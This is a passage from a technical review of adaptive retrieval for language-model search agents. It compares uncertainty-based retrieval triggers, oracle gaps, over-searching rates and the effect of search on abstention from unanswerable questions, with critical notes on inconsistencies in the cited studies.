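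The version trained on SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages, output the retrieval token for 84% of questions. On those questions, its accuracy was 33.4% with a retrieved passage and 9.9% without. On the others, it was 57.7% with a passage and 62.9% without, so the token separated questions where retrieval helps from questions where it hurts. Overall accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 36.6% for a model trained to retrieve every time. The gain is small because the model still answered incorrectly on two in three of the questions for which it retrieved a passage. Labruna and colleagues identify the retriever as the main bottleneck, since accuracy was much higher with passages known to contain the answer. Self-RAG, a related method, also trains the model to output tokens that request retrieval, as well as tokens that assess the retrieved passages.

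Some methods use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. SeaKR (2024) computes an uncertainty score from them and retrieves when the score passes a threshold. SeaKR's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.78, the highest in the 2025 comparison, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

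A system can measure agreement between samples without access to activations or probabilities. It asks the model the same question several times and retrieves if the answers differ. This misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. Rowen (2024) is meant to expose such mistakes by comparing answers in English and Chinese, or answers from different models, but one version needed about 29 model calls per NQ question.

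Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since it only requires asking the model how likely it is to be right. MetaRAG gets its belief score from a yes-or-no version of that question.

### A threshold rule on two questions

*Think-then-Act* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2024) asked gpt-3.5-turbo for a confidence score between 0 and 1 and retrieved whenever the score was below 0.5. One of its examples asks whether a lapidary, a person who cuts gemstones, works with items that geologists study. The model split this into two questions and gave a confidence of 0.4 for which materials a lapidary works with and 0.5 for what geologists study, so it retrieved for the first and answered the second from memory. It would have retrieved for both questions if the threshold had been 0.6, and for neither if it had been 0.4.

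Suppose that both confidence scores are exactly right, that each search carries a penalty of c = 0.08, and that a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer (L = 0). Suppose also that the collection has almost nothing on lapidaries but a good page on geology, so that a search would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.45 on the first question and from 0.50 to 0.90 on the second. The gain is 0.05 on the first question, which is less than the penalty, and 0.40 on the second. The agent should search only for the second, which is the opposite of what the rule does.

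Rearranging the inequality shows where the rule goes wrong. Searching pays when

p0 < p1 − c/(1 + L).

The right cut-off for the model's confidence is thus 0.37 for the lapidary question and 0.82 for the geology question. A single cut-off is correct only if p1 is about the same for all questions. If a search always gave an 80% chance of a right answer, the cut-off would be 0.72 for every question, and the agent should search for both questions.

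*Think-then-Act* scored 56.9% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 52.3% for always retrieving. But it also rewrites unclear questions before retrieving, so those two scores don't show how much of the gain came from choosing when to retrieve. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) varied the uncertainty threshold that triggers retrieval and found that retrieving more often improved accuracy slightly, while retrieving less often reduced it very little. If accuracy barely depends on the threshold, most retrievals near it don't affect whether the answer is correct.

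### Do elaborate triggers beat simple ones?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared eight published retrieval systems and 27 general measures of uncertainty. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a BM25 retriever over Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six sets. For the uncertainty measures, the model answers from memory, a small classifier turns the uncertainty score into a decision about whether to retrieve, and the system retrieves at most once.

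The table gives the results for three of the sets. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer. The last two columns give per-question averages for NQ, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), in that order.

| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | Retrievals | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
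| IRCoT (retrieve until the reasoning reaches an answer) | 47.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 2.70 / 2.74 / 4.38 | 2.7 / 2.7 / 4.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG (question complexity) | 49.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 0.98 / 0.54 / 2.64 | 2.0 / 1.5 / 5.2 |
| FLARE (token probability) | 45.0 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 2.07 / 1.39 / 2.85 | 3.1 / 2.1 / 3.9 |
| DRAGIN (probability and attention) | 48.0 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 2.24 / 2.06 / 2.92 | 4.5 / 4.1 / 5.8 |
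| SeaKR (internal states) | 40.6 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 2.44 | 14.6 / 14.6 / 12.3 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 51.2 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 0.58 / 0.22 / 0.97 | 1.6 / 1.2 / 2.0 |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 0.73 / 0.22 / 0.95 | 1.7 / 1.2 / 2.0 |
| Mean token entropy | 49.8 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 0.88 / 0.30 / 0.93 | 1.9 / 1.3 / 1.9 |

On the single-hop sets, the elaborate systems do not score well enough to justify their extra model calls. The simple measures do best on NQ and come within two points of DRAGIN on TriviaQA, with less than a third of its model calls. With 500 questions per set, the standard deviation of each score is about two points, so most score differences within a column could be due to chance, but the difference in model calls is too large for chance to explain.

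On 2WikiMultiHopQA, systems that can retrieve several times score seven or eight points higher than one-lookup methods. The gain probably comes from the second and third lookups rather than the trigger, because IRCoT, which keeps retrieving until its reasoning reaches an answer, does as well as Adaptive-RAG and DRAGIN. Their triggers do save retrievals, as Adaptive-RAG matches IRCoT's accuracy with 2.64 retrievals instead of 4.38.

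The table seems to undercount the model calls used by the simple measures that rely on sampling. It lists 1.6 calls for answer similarity on NQ, which equals one call for the first answer plus 0.58 for the answers after retrieval, so the extra samples appear to be left out. Token entropy needs no extra samples and performs about as well.

Later work mostly supports this. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) used one of the simplest signals, the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer the model gives from memory. Adding entropy, question length and the margin between the two most likely tokens did not make the signal better overall at ranking which questions a first retrieved passage would help.

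*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues for training models to signal their uncertainty. On 500 questions from each of five datasets, a model trained to state its confidence outperformed FLARE and DRAGIN while retrieving far less often. A second version, trained to write a marker whenever it became uncertain during its reasoning, retrieved more and did best on some of the datasets. Stated confidence was the better signal for deciding once per question whether to retrieve. The trigger is still simple at inference time, but the model needs extra training.

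The simple measures transfer imperfectly to new question sets, which matters for deployment. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifier on one question set and applied it to another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. But the classifier became noticeably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and it tended to retrieve more often. Measuring only accuracy would miss most of this over-searching.

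### How far triggers fall short of an oracle

An oracle is a hypothetical trigger that always makes the better choice between retrieving and answering from memory. Marina and colleagues report an oracle's accuracy for the same model, retriever and questions, limited to one lookup per question. In the table below, the "best trigger" is whichever of the 27 uncertainty measures scored highest on that question set. The last column is the oracle's accuracy minus the accuracy of memory alone, which equals the percentage of questions that retrieval turns from wrong to right.

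| Question set | Memory | Always retrieve | Best trigger | Oracle | Corrected by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 60.8 | 16.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 18.4 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 | 10.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 | 17.4 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 5.8 |

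The fairest baseline for each dataset is the better of the two fixed policies. Over that baseline, the best trigger closed 26% of the gap to the oracle on TriviaQA, between 8% and 14% on NQ, SQuAD, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, and none of it on MuSiQue. These figures are biased upward because they come from picking the best of 27 measures after seeing the results.

The oracle also retrieves more than it needs to. On NQ, it retrieves for the 55% of questions the model gets wrong from memory, but retrieval corrects the answer on only 16% of all questions. An oracle that retrieved only when it helped would reach the same 60.8% with less than a third of the lookups. So even a trigger that predicted memory failures perfectly would over-search heavily on NQ.

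Real signals may never fully close the gap with the oracle. The oracle gets credit for every lucky guess, whether the model guessed from memory or from a misread passage, and no signal can predict which guesses will be lucky.

Dong and colleagues derive how much a perfect choice of when to retrieve can improve accuracy. Let r be the share of questions that retrieval corrects and h the share that it spoils. A perfect choice is right whenever the answer with or without retrieval is right, so its accuracy is r higher than always answering from memory and h higher than always retrieving. It therefore beats the better of these two fixed policies by exactly the smaller of r and h. If retrieval rarely spoils an answer, always retrieving is nearly as accurate as a perfect choice, and no trigger can improve on it much.

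Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were tested with two sources of passages. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of questions correctly from memory. Reading five passages from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, corrected 33.7% of the answers and turned 3.7% from right to wrong. Choosing perfectly when to retrieve could therefore improve on always retrieving by only 3.7 points. With five passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, retrieval corrected 14.7% of the answers and turned 13.2% from right to wrong, so the possible gain was 13.2 points. Adaptive retrieval can help most when the retriever is weak compared with what the model already remembers.

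### Against cheaper rivals

Researchers usually compare adaptive methods with a system that reads a large, fixed number of passages for every question. Dong and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the best policy that ignores the question and reads no more passages on average than the adaptive method. Such a policy might read one passage for every question, or one for a random half of them.

When the budget was half a passage per question, some questions had to go without a passage. The confidence trigger scored 1.0 to 7.5 points higher than choosing those questions at random in all seven settings.

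With a budget of one passage or more, the trigger's advantage shrank to at most 1.1 points where passages came from the small pools. When the baseline could also use two or three passages for every question, the trigger fell behind by as much as 2.1 points. On the Wikipedia index, the trigger kept a lead of about five points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA while retrieving for only 39% of questions at a budget of two passages. For Qwen3-32B on NQ at the same budget, it led by 3.5 points when an answer only had to contain the reference answer, but by 0.6 points on exact match. Across the seven settings, the trigger achieved between 0% and 30% of the gain an oracle would have achieved with the same budget.

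The trigger also takes time, because the model has to answer from memory before the system can measure its confidence. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the Wikipedia index, this took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. The trigger therefore saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 107/132, or 81%, of the questions. At equal total time, it did worse than the simple policies in all the pool settings, though it kept 4.4 points of its lead in the best Wikipedia case.

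Those timings assume a local index that returns a passage in 18 milliseconds. Compared with searching, the trigger would take less time or money if the search service were slower or charged a fee, or if the signal needed one pass through the model instead of a complete answer.

### Why a good estimate can make a bad trigger

A signal that ranks questions well can still save no retrievals if the threshold is badly set. On TriviaQA, SeaKR's signal was the best of those compared at separating what the model knew from what it didn't, but the system's threshold classed every question as unknown, so it retrieved once for each.

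Calibrating the confidence scores did not change any retrieval decisions in the 50 cases Dong and colleagues checked. They converted their raw scores into probabilities that matched the observed accuracy much more closely, which cut the average calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.334 to 0.061 for Qwen3-8B. But the conversion kept the questions in the same order, and they tuned the threshold on sample questions for both the raw scores and the probabilities, so the same questions fell on each side of it. Calibration does matter for a rule with a preset cut-off, such as 0.5, or one that compares the probability with a cost, as in the formula above.

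Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If an agent searches only when confidence is below a threshold, a threshold under 0.9 misses all of these errors, and one above 0.9 also triggers searches for the nine in ten answers that were already right.

Confidence estimates also don't measure whether the retriever will find a useful passage. For 49% of PopQA questions, davinci-003 answered wrongly both with and without a retrieved passage. A signal that flagged all of these questions would have correctly identified gaps in the model's memory, but the retrieval it triggered would not have corrected the answers. Retrieval can also add uncertainty when passages are irrelevant or contradict each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore judges retrieval useful only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds, and notes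 that standard measures may miss a conflict between the evidence and the model's answer.

These signals can also fail when a fact has changed. A model may be confident about who leads a large country because its training data stated it thousands of times, but the answer may have been right only until an election last month. Most of the signals in this section would indicate that search is unnecessary, because the country is popular, the question is simple, the token probabilities are high and repeated samples agree. The agent would need a sense of which facts change, such as office holders, prices and records, and how old its knowledge is. These comparisons use fixed questions with fixed reference answers, so they can't show how often this failure occurs. It is probably more common for an agent that searches the live web than for one that searches an old copy of Wikipedia.

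Search agents decide again after every result, but a signal that predicts whether the first retrieval will help may not predict whether further retrieval will. In tests by Dong and colleagues, confidence in the answer from memory predicted moderately well whether a first passage would correct or spoil an answer, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance. Similarity scores from the retriever did better in two of the pool settings, at 0.69 and 0.61, but not on the Wikipedia index.

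The extra passages in that test came from the same query, whereas an agent would normally write a new one, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, it suggests that an agent can't rely on its initial confidence estimate throughout a search. It would need to update the estimate based on what it finds and, as a separate step, act on it.

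## Whether agents act on what they know

An agent can make poor search decisions for two reasons. It may lack usable information about its own knowledge, so it can't tell which questions it would get right without searching. Or it may have that information but not use it when deciding whether to search. To separate the two, researchers compare what a model knows, or claims to know, with when it searches.

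### What an agent claims to know

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for searches that an agent had already made, though they don't name the model or the question set. For each search, they asked the model to answer the query from memory and to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer accurately without searching. They then grouped the searches by the result of the forced-answer test from DAS.

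| Type of search | Share of searches | Right from memory | Claimed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-search | 19.02% | 23.56% | 57.50% |
| Useful search | 80.98% | 14.23% | 48.59% |

The 24% accuracy in the first row comes from the memory test, whereas DAS uses the agent's forced answer to identify over-search and counts a search only if that answer is correct. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the agent keeps everything it has retrieved when it gives its forced answer to the original question. In the memory test, the model answers the search query from internal knowledge, apparently without the retrieved passages. In the perfume example, a model that couldn't recall Britney Spears's birthplace could still give the right forced answer, because a passage it had already retrieved mentioned McComb.

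An agent can have enough evidence to answer without remembering the fact, so the 24% doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent has poor self-awareness. It is also unclear how they graded the answers from memory, because question sets normally have a reference answer for the whole question, not for every query an agent might write.

The two rows together are better evidence of poor self-knowledge. Over all searches, the model claimed to know the answer 50% of the time but was right from memory only 16% of the time. If it had acted on its claims, it would have skipped half its searches and been wrong on at least two-thirds of those, so searching anyway was usually the better choice.

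The comparison doesn't show how much the agent's belief influences its decisions, because it leaves out the steps at which the agent chose to answer. If the agent claimed to know the answer at 90% of those steps, its choices would follow its beliefs fairly well, even though the beliefs were too optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested entropy as a signal. It barely separated needless searches from useful ones (AUROC 0.53) but was somewhat better at separating right final answers from wrong ones (0.64).

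### Confidence in the wording of a query

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities an agent assigns to its own queries reflect self-knowledge. They had four Search-R1 agents based on Qwen2.5-3B attempt each question five times. They scored each attempt by the lowest token probability in its search queries, then compared the accuracy of higher-scoring and lower-scoring attempts.

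This gave 16 comparisons across four multi-hop question sets. The higher-scoring attempts were more accurate in ten and equally accurate in the other six, with an average gain of about 1.9 points. The largest gain, from 6.3% to 12.5% on Bamboogle, may come from very few questions, since one and two correct answers out of 16 would give the same percentages.

Wu and colleagues interpret the score as the agent's certainty about the limits of its knowledge. But the score depends on the words of the query, which the agent writes after it has decided to search. A low probability may therefore reflect uncertainty about wording, as with FLARE. An agent can also write a very predictable query for something it already knows. When an agent that Wu and colleagues trained to make confident searches was asked which country a football club is in, its query repeated the question with a confidence of 0.99,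 but copied words are easy to predict whether or not the search is necessary.

The number of searches also affects the score. The lowest probability across four queries will tend to be lower than the lowest in one, so the low-scoring group may contain more attempts in which the agent struggled and kept searching. The results suggest that low-probability queries often accompany wrong answers, but not that the agent was unsure whether to search. A more direct measure would compare the probability of starting a search with the probability of starting an answer.

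### Commercial models with web search

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested whether commercial models use their built-in web search when they need it. The November 2025 version covered GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a 2026 revision added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The static part has 783 questions about facts from before the models' training cut-offs, such as who ran an organisation in 2016. Each model answered them once without search and once with up to two searches, and stated its confidence each time. The dynamic part has 288 questions about things that changed after the cut-offs, with words such as "currently" to signal that the answer must be up to date.

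| Model | Static accuracy with search | Dynamic questions searched | Dynamic accuracy | Calibration error without / with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.6% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 0.10 / 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 91.0% | 60.8% | 0.14 / 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 71.4% | 0.10 / 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 93.9% | 66.2% | 0.08 / 0.21 |

On the dynamic questions, the models failed to search 6% to 12.5% of the time, despite the cues. These are clear cases of under-searching, because the old answer was always wrong. But most of the errors came after a search. Kale checked failures by hand and often found poor queries or poor sources. For example, one model needed to find out who an organisation's chief executive was in 2016 but searched only for "OKF CEO", which returned the current one.

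The static questions are more informative about self-knowledge. Although the facts were old enough to be in the training data, GPT-5-mini answered only 52.3% correctly without search and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41.4%. Kale's counts imply that GPT-5-mini searched on about 97% of the questions it got wrong from memory and 60% of those it got right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 95% and 75%. Both models therefore rarely skipped a necessary search, but they made many unnecessary ones.

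GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to search did depend on whether it could answer from memory. It was right from memory on 40% of the questions it searched and about 94% of those it didn't, as one would expect if it skipped searching only when its confidence was very high. This may be sensible when a search costs about one cent. Searching corrected 246 of its wrong answers and made 26 of its correct answers wrong.

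These counts may be unreliable. In the first version of the study, Kale assigned them to the two models the other way round, which can't be right, because GPT-5-mini would then have correctly answered more unsearched questions than there were. Even with the revised counts, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with search could be at most 81.7%, not 84.6%. The figures for the larger models also conflict. Kale gives both 352 and 439 as the total number of searches by GPT-5 on the same dynamic questions.

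Without search, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.11. Stating 52% confidence on every question would have scored 0.25. With search, the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose for all four models, reaching 0.27 for GPT-5-mini. Kale attributes the rise to overconfidence, which can't fully explain GPT-5-mini's error. The model was right 84.6% of the time with search, so claiming complete certainty on every question would have produced an error of only 0.15. Either it also understated its confidence on many answers, or the calibration figures come from a different set of questions.

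GPT-5-mini searched much more selectively in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), which tested commercial models on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the general questions and 90% to 92% of the news questions. The general questions were very easy for the models, which all answered at least 98.5% of them correctly without search. Kale's static questions were harder, and each contained a date or other reference to time, which may also have prompted searches.

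The wording of a question affected whether the models searched. When a news question contained a cue such as "recent" or "2025", GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 82% without one. Some of what looks like self-knowledge is therefore a response to words that usually indicate new information. This habit is useful, but it doesn't help when a question about a recent event contains no such words.

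Mistral Small, by contrast, searched on only 20% of the news questions, though it was right on 38 of the 39 it searched. On 90 of the 152 it left unsearched, it chose "not enough information" instead of searching. It almost never chose that option on general questions when tested without search, so it wasn't simply inclined to abstain. It seems to detect gaps in its knowledge without searching to fill them.

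The test setup may have contributed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but a coding error kept this instruction from GPT-5-mini. They also excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash from their comparisons because their code recorded a search on every question. They couldn't interpret the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often abstained after apparently searching.

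### Information the model doesn't use

A model may have more information about its limits than it can express in text. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for this information in the activations of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. The models could use a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. The researchers first had each model answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question.

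On TruthfulQA, the models' decisions conflicted with this measure of need on 30.8% to 41.8% of questions. The models needed the tool on only 26% to 31% of questions, so every model would have had fewer conflicts if it had never searched. Qwen3-8B, for example, searched on 32% of the questions where it needed the tool and 18% of those where it didn't.

Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict from the activations whether the model needed the tool, and another to predict whether the model would use it. The second probe worked well on both arithmetic and TruthfulQA. The first worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a long sum looks difficult while a hard factual question can look easy. Just before the model began its response, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. In most of the conflicts, the first probe correctly identified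 whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe gave a very confident prediction.

To test whether this information was useful, the researchers made two models follow the first probe on new TruthfulQA questions. Conflicts fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the models had never searched, the rates would have been about 26% and 28%, so the probe identified many of the questions on which they needed to search.

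This doesn't prove that the models "know" when they need a tool. The researchers trained the probe on the results of ten trial runs per question, and the models had no access to those results. A probe can find information in the activations that the model has not learned to use. The measure of need also counts a model as needing the tool even when the model is right nine times in ten, and the measure doesn't establish that a search would help.

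Asking the models directly gave much worse results. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers and actual need was at most 0.19, and Llama-3.1-8B always answered that it did not need the tool. Asking first also changed whether the models used the tool on 21% to 35% of questions. The "Yes" and "No" replies in the DAS comparison may therefore understate how much information the agent has about its own knowledge, and may not match the belief, if any, that guides its normal behaviour.

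### Knowing is only part of the decision

A model that knows how likely it is to answer correctly from memory must still compare that with its chance of being right after a search, and account for any penalty for searching. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated expert instead of a search engine. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or take the expert's answer. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer none. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy and the number of points the model would lose by asking.

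All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but their requests largely didn't depend on the expert's accuracy or the penalty for asking. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6. With a 1.5-point penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer from the model itself, yet the models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

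The models could read the numbers but had trouble using them. In a separate numerical task, they chose the higher-scoring action on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials when the prompt supplied both expected scores, but on only 58.5% to 69.0% when they had to calculate the scores themselves.

You et al. also tested a simple external rule for choosing between a model's answer and the expert's. On TriviaQA, with eight models, the rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's average accuracy, without its confidence on individual questions, did just as well. The improvement therefore came from accounting for the costs and the expert's accuracy, not from better self-knowledge. A search agent has a harder task, because nobody tells it how likely a search is to succeed.

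### Poor self-knowledge or a missing link to action?

Zhang and colleagues think the main problem is that agents don't know what they know. Cheng and colleagues think that models often have the necessary information but don't act on it correctly. If Zhang and colleagues are right, making an agent follow its beliefs more closely could make it worse, since it would skip searches it needed. Training could improve an agent's decisions without teaching it anything new about its own knowledge if Cheng and colleagues are right.

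Fine-tuning experiments by You and colleagues give some support to the second view. Training three models to decide better when to ask for help reduced the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%. Their accuracy without help changed by at most one percentage point and their calibration changed little, so poor self-knowledge can't have been the main limit on their decisions. But the training may mostly have taught them to respond to costs, and it made their choices less consistent across situations where asking had the same expected score.

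Whether agents act on what they know probably depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's confidence without search was informative, and its search decisions partly reflected what it knew. The small open models in Cheng and colleagues' tests gave almost useless answers about whether they needed help, although their activations contained better information. The agent in the DAS comparison made claims of knowledge that were wrong so often that acting on them more consistently would probably have reduced its accuracy. MetaRAG guards against this by rewarding consistency between belief and action only when the final answer is correct.

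## Searching when nothing is gained

A search can't improve an answer if the model already remembers it, if no answer exists, if the query will return passages the agent has already read, or if only the user knows the missing detail. Agents search in all four situations. Studies use different methods to detect these searches, so the rates below are best compared within a single study.

### Answers the model already knows

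In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents based on Qwen2.5-7B that learned to search by reinforcement learning, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. By their memory-with-context test, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps across the four datasets combined, and R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2%. Both agents over-searched whether they made few or many searches on a question. A smaller Search-R1 agent, based on Qwen2.5-3B, could have skipped 21.1%.

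Qwen2.5-7B can answer at most a quarter of the questions in any of these sets from memory. Many of the needless searches were therefore probably for single facts within a question that the model couldn't answer as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues applied the forced-answer test to a wider range of models. The two Qwen agents in the table learned to search through reinforcement learning. The other four are general-purpose models in a workflow called Search-o1, which gives a model a search tool without training it further. Each cell lists the figures for NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, in that order.

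| Model | Searches per question | Over-search rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 2.01 / 2.64 / 3.20 | 32.8% / 30.2% / 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 1.02 / 1.46 / 2.17 | 32.3% / 29.3% / 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 / 1.79 / 2.65 | 14.7% / 25.9% / 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.23 / 1.77 / 2.31 | 12.4% / 18.6% / 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.59 / 0.40 / 0.39 | 16.0% / 11.7% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.14 / 1.38 / 1.60 | 29.1% / 43.7% / 2.2% |

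The rates for the general-purpose models look unreliable. DeepSeek-V3's rate falls from 43.7% on HotpotQA to 2.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although both question sets are multi-hop and the model was about equally accurate on both. All the accuracy scores for these four models are whole percentages, which could be due to rounding or small samples.

Agents with similar rates can also make very different numbers of needless searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rate is 25.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39.2% for the 7B Qwen agent. If these are shares of searches, which Zhang and colleagues don't make clear, Gemini made about 0.1 needless searches per question and the Qwen agent about 1.25.

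On all three question sets, the over-search rate was highest at the first step. The agent has retrieved nothing at that point, so a correct forced answer can come only from memory or luck. The rate then fell, perhaps partly because the agent had already finished the easier questions. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA it rose to 27.4% at the third step, when an agent may also be searching for something it has already found.

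The first search often seems to be automatic. *SAAS* measured how often agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct searched on questions they could have answered without searching. StepSearch, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, searched on 99.9% of these questions, and even the agent that *SAAS* trained to avoid such searches did so on 45.9%. The share of redundant searches was much lower, at 24.3% for StepSearch and 6.3% for the *SAAS* agent. Commercial models can be more selective, as GPT-5-mini was in Kale's study.

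Zhang and colleagues' HotpotQA rates of 73.8% on comparison questions and 31.9% on bridge questions probably overstate the effect of question type, because lucky guesses raise the comparison rate. If the model knew the answer to 48% of the comparison questions and guessed between two candidates on the rest, the measured rate would be 74%. The gap due to knowledge would then be about 16 points, compared with the measured 42. The agent made about 2.6 searches per question on both types.

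Over-search also became less common as questions required more supporting facts, falling from 42.3% with two facts to 29.3% with four and 10.0% with five or more. The last group may be tiny, since its accuracy and both its error rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with only ten questions. The over-search rate barely varied with human annotators' difficulty ratings, at 40.2% for easy questions, 39.4% for medium ones and 40.2% for hard ones.

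### Questions that have no answer

The question sets above contain only questions with known answers, but people also ask about things that nobody knows or that aren't true. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests how search affects a model's responses to such questions. The team, from Apple and Duke University, built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable.

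The questions fall into three categories:

- Answer unknown (292 questions): future events and unsolved problems, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup.
- False premise (384 questions): questions that assume something untrue, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- Underspecified context (512 questions): questions that lack a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

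Each category has as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, and the researchers matched the two groups for length and similarity of meaning. They also removed questions that a search might make answerable. One such question, about when a television character died, had no answer when it was written because the character was still alive in the show.

The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which here includes asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search: GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B. The models could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times, and each search returned three passages. The table gives the average scores across the nine models.

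| Category | Correct answers without / with search | Correct abstentions without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% / 60.2% | 65.0% / 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% / 65.3% | 69.6% / 60.7% |
| Underspecified context | 73.8% / 80.6% | 27.7% / 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% / 68.8% | 54.7% / 47.7% |

Search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the scores without search. They also state that correct abstention fell most on underspecified questions. This is true in relative terms, but in percentage points it fell most on questions with false premises.

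Much of the average fall comes from Hermes3-3B, whose abstention score dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their answer accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. Abstention scores fell for seven of the eight and rose slightly for Kimi-K2. The harm therefore seems to be common but usually small.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 84 of 100 responses. In ten of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labeled the response an abstention and the human did not. These errors would affect the comparison only if their rate differed with and without search.

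A search can turn a good response into a bad one. When asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search explained that nobody has shown that Atlantis existed. With one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts identify with Atlantis. When asked who was playing when "the shooting" started, Llama-3.2-3B without search asked which shooting the user meant. With one search, it picked a 2004 nightclub shooting and named the band on stage.

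Xie and colleagues also estimated how many unnecessary searches six of the models made when they responded correctly. They removed searches from the end of each transcript, made the model respond at each point, and counted the fewest searches that still led to a correct response as the number needed. The models averaged 0.620 searches per question but needed only 0.364, so about 41% of their searches were unnecessary. They made 70.5% more searches than they needed, with a range from 43.0% for Mistral-Small-24B to 84.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Like the minimum count in *SAAS*, this method counts a lucky guess as proof that the remaining searches were unnecessary. It also leaves out questions that the models got wrong, on which they may have searched even more.

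### The cost of a correct response

To combine accuracy and cost, Xie and colleagues use tokens per correctness (TPC):

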